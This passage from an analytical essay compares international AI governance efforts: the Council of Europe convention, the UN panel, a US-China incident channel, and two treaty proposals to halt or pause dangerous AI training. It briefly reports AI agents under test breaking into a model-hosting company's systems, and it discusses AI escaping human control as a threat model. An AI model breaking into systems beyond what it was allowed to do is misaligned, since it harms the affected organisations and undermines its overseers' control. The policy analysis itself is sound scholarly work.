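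Article 16 also covers bans, but it only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered banning face recognition in public squares and decided against it would have met this requirement. The article applies to uses of AI, not to the development of more powerful systems. The convention mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention would therefore do little to stop a company from training a model that it could not control.

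A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The Oviedo Convention, by contrast, does not allow national security as a reason for restricting the rights it protects. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions as a usual result of having to satisfy many nations. That is probably true, since the signatories include several states with large AI programmes for intelligence and defence. But the exemptions let a government take an AI system out of the convention's reach by deciding for itself that the system is a security matter.

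The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Union is not a member. In late October, the Union was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Signing is easy, keeping to it is harder"). It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works as a signal. A government that signs can say it supports the first binding treaty on AI without yet having to change its laws. Ratification takes parliamentary time and would also start a conference of the parties that interprets the text and reviews each party's reports. The conference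 could not punish anyone, but over time it might settle what the vague duties require, and governments may not want to give up the freedom to interpret those duties themselves while their competitors keep it.

### The UN panel and the September call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with no power to make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the research evidence every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies and researchers compare policies, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

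A scientific panel can still make agreement easier. Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to deeper cuts in harmful chemicals as evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, but they already had a treaty that set out how to respond to such evidence. The AI panel has no such treaty. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the attack had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, but its statement did not oblige any government to act.

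That attack was one of the reasons for "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders launched in September 2026 during the General Assembly. They came from 20 countries and the European Union, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory tests and outside review. They want governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set standards, check compliance and call states together when an AI system crosses a set level of capability.

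The United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign the call. The Tribune suggests that India is keeping its options open, having long argued that rules must not make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent. The call is only a political declaration, and most of the companies it concerns are in countries that did not sign. The signatories could still impose the same tests on any company that wants to sell in their markets. Similarly, exporters of modified crops that never joined the Cartagena Protocol still had to obey importing countries' laws.

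### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call super intelligence. It also announced a channel for incidents and said the next meeting would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Yang (2026) wrote in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the channel at first amounted to an open line between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

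Experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers about what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that enters websites or networks in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. Triolo added that neither government could report incidents that its own companies had not reported to it, so both would first need domestic reporting rules.

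Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of the agreement. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a person. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a truck as its target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. On the same days, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

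In its account of Xi's meeting with Trump, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for joint work against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

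By early December, neither government had said much about any formal round of the Dialogue in November. The Dialogue still had no published threshold. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced American chips, and Beijing had objected. The two governments were therefore treating AI both as a common risk and as a contest between them, sometimes in the same week. They had done something similar under President Biden, who agreed with Xi in November 2024 that people, not machines, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, while his administration limited chip sales to China.

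### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, have drafted a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's limits would apply as soon as it took effect, without waiting for something to go wrong, and would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

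The main prohibition concerns training, the process in which a model learns from data. A common measure of the scale of training is the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, known as FLOP.

| Size of a training run | What the draft says |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

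The upper limit is low compared with the computing used for some existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Engineers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a model trained at the limit in five years would be much more capable than one trained there today.

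For that reason the draft also restricts research. Coalition members would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence, mainly research on training methods, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. People could still use existing models, and the drafters want the research bans to be as narrow as possible. They cite the limits that states already place on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

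Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so the coalition would check compliance by finding existing chips and tracking every new one. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inside those buildings, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.

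Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit would therefore make it slow and awkward to break the main prohibition in secret, but it would do little to stop someone from skipping the approval that smaller runs require.

The draft treaty would give members security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that refuse to join. Under its article on "protective actions", if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware by force. Except in an emergency, they would first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.

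### A treaty that waits for a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a milder agreement in late 2024, the conditional AI safety treaty. States including at least the United States and China would agree to halt dangerous training if AI came too close to escaping human control. The idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended, in which developers agree in advance what they will do if a system shows a particular dangerous ability.

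Public AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide when that point had come. Each government would then stop any potentially unsafe training within its borders. Existing models would be unaffected, as would systems built for one task, such as forecasting the weather. A company could continue with general systems if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, the level that society accepts for nuclear reactors, according to the proposal. A fuller version from 2025 adds audits of models, security and management for all training above a certain scale, and would allow the network of institutes to order a pause.

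The original proposal includes little on verification and names no penalties. It predicts that signatories will have their own reasons to verify each other's compliance and to prevent anyone else from building uncontrollable AI. They may, but states had similar reasons to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention when it was signed in 1972, and the Soviet Union violated it for two decades.

The risk figure is also hard to use. An engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that escape control, so a company and a regulator could reach very different figures from the same tests and have no agreed way to choose between them. The proposal also relied on the institutes because they were public bodies, independent of the companies. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety"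 from their names, and the American one answers to the commerce secretary, whose department also runs the chip controls against China. If a verdict halted American or Chinese training, it would be hard to tell whether it was based on safety or on the rivalry between the two countries.

### Applying the six questions

| Question | Council of Europe convention | US-China dialogue and channel | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
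|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments blame an adversary or an activity? | Uses of AI that violate rights | AI incidents | Large training runs and some research | Training too close to loss of control |
| Whom do they protect? | People whom AI systems affect | The two countries | Humanity | Humanity |
| Who decides? | Each party, with a conference to review them | The two governments | A council that starts with the United States and China | Public safety institutes |
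| Do they suspend rules or make them? | Make them | Neither so far | Make them | Make them, to apply later |
| Is the proposer bound too? | Yes, except on security and defence | No legal duty on either side | Yes | Yes, once the institutes give the warning |
| Is the danger imminent or still to come? | Partly present already | Already occurring on a small scale | Still to come, perhaps soon | Still to come |

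The MIRI draft does best on the fifth question. MIRI is not a government, but its staff openly acknowledge that they are asking their own country to give up a lead in AI. The convention restricts its members least where they would find restraint hardest. The conditional treaty should be easier to sign because it requires almost nothing of a government at first. It would restrict governments most when AI had become most valuable, and a government could then dispute the warning or leave.

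### Would strong enforcement bring the emergency back?

Most of the MIRI draft can be enforced without declaring an emergency, like a building code. A state that joined and then hid a data centre would face inspections and sanctions that it had accepted when it signed. Even a harsh penalty is ordinary law if the parties agreed to it beforehand and it applies to all of them.

Force against a state that never joined an agreement is harder to reconcile with an approach based on agreement. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an armed attack in any usual sense. A government that bombed a data centre abroad would have to argue that the danger was too grave for the ordinary limits to apply. That argument would be a securitising move, with humanity as the referent object and the data centre's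 owner as the enemy. It would also rest on intelligence that might be wrong, as the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was in 2003.

Supporters can reply that such attacks might happen without any treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which great powers deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI facilities. Without a common rule, each state has to guess how far its rival has gone. A treaty would at least provide inspectors, a numerical limit and a series of milder steps before anyone used force.

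The reply is a good one for the treaty's members. For states outside it, the treaty would still become a security measure, and the threat of force might push a frightened government to hide or rush its work. The drafters' best protection against this is wide membership, because with fewer states outside the treaty, members would have to consider force less often. The conditional treaty avoids this problem by having no penalties, but it therefore relies on good faith when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

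### Verification and rivalry

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could verify such agreements. Several writers in Hatz's review point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do most of the development. Inspection also involves a trade-off between transparency and security, since an inspector who sees what a data centre is computing may learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues answer that chips are physical and expensive and come from few sources, and that limited monitors built into them could reveal less than an inspector would see.

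The case for monitoring is convincing for chips but much less so for research. A new training method can begin as a page of mathematics, and a government would have to watch its own scientists closely to find every such page. The drafters concede that better methods could weaken the agreement, and that monitoring might become impossible if chip factories spread or AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They argue that these risks are a reason to act quickly.

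Rivalry is the objection with the most evidence. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at a panel held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz discusses, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a competitor to release an immature system sooner. Bessent has said that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a halt would give up that defence.

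The drafters reply that the American lead is smaller than it looks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, anyone else would need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the draft needs both governments to join first and everyone else soon after. The short lead also gives each government a reason to agree, because a few months would not be enough time to make superintelligence safe.

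The conditional treaty is more exposed to rivalry because it waits for a warning. Critics say it lets everyone race to the brink and hope to stop there. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also covers, found that Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's main ideas despite its secrecy. He concluded that a team that left its safety work to the last moment would have little time for it, with rivals close behind. But governments that will not accept a halt today might accept one after a frightening incident, and having the text ready would help.

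### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt to AI training above 10²⁴ operations would sacrifice far more benefits than the limits that scientists proposed for mirror bacteria would. Doctors, programmers and companies already rely on models trained with more computation than that, and expect better ones. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, compared worrying about extinction from AI to worrying about the safety of jet airliners in 1920. If he is right, the world would give up cures and growth to avoid an imaginary danger.

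Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would do harm, including to industry and financial markets, but say it is justified to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave lower odds, and the survey measured their opinions rather than the actual risk. Nearly everyone would accept the halt if the chance of extinction really were one in ten and no less harmful remedy existed. The dispute is over whether those two conditions hold, and in particular whether researchers could learn to control superintelligence while companies keep building towards it.

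The same limits would put great power in a few hands. In the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern everyone's use of advanced chips. A university in Lagos or São Paulo that owned 20 chips would need foreign approval to house them. The Tribune already calls the US-China dialogue a duopoly and expresses concern that it will one day set rules for countries that had no part in it. Hatz notes that the same complaint is made about the nuclear order and about plans in which a club of advanced states controls the supply of chips.

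The drafters say that a smaller council can change the rules faster, and that it could grow. They accept that the system would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but think it would open fewer than a race in which one government or company might end up as the only one with superintelligence. Nobody can test that comparison in advance. A larger council would reduce the risk of domination, and the leaders who signed the September call have in effect asked for one through the UN.

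### Is AI like a missile or like a pathogen?

Much of this debate borrows from the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz lists common criticisms of the comparison, including that a bomb is a narrow kind of weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that people disagree much more about AI's dangers. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides precise terms for strategic problems, helps writers avoid plans that failed, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. Writers can also learn from policies that worked for uranium but would not work for AI.

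Boudreaux and colleagues use the failure of the Baruch Plan to warn that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later because by then the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. On this reading, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on much until each believes that the other could seriously hurt it and that restraint would help both.

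The incident channel comes from the same history. Commentators have compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Yang thinks this comparison fits only part of the problem. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places, and have officers who answer for them up a chain of command, whereas AI models move freely. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small share of the traffic in February 2026 to more than half in September. If thousands of firms have copied a dangerous model, the danger can spread before two governments have spoken. Yang would treat it like a pathogen, and wanted the summit to build an early-warning system.

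Health officials already have such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must assess whether an unusual outbreak has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If any two apply, the government has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization. The attack on Hugging Face would have met at least two of these criteria if officials had applied them to computer networks. The US-China channel has no rules this definite.

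The pathogen comparison has weaknesses. No company earns money from a virus or competes to make it stronger, and an AI developer that reports an accident may reveal its methods to a rival. Governments have also concealed outbreaks, as China did with SARS in 2003, and the health regulations don't penalise them for it. The comparison also doesn't help with an army that intends to use AI as a weapon, which is where a limit like the one Bessent described would matter.

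Whether AI is compared to a missile or a disease outbreak affects who has to take part. If AI is like a missile, two governments can do most of what is needed, and each will look first at what the other might do. If it is like an outbreak, a problem can begin anywhere, including in a country with no leading AI company. A warning system for AI would then also need the states that signed the September call, as well as India, Japan and Britain, which did not sign it.
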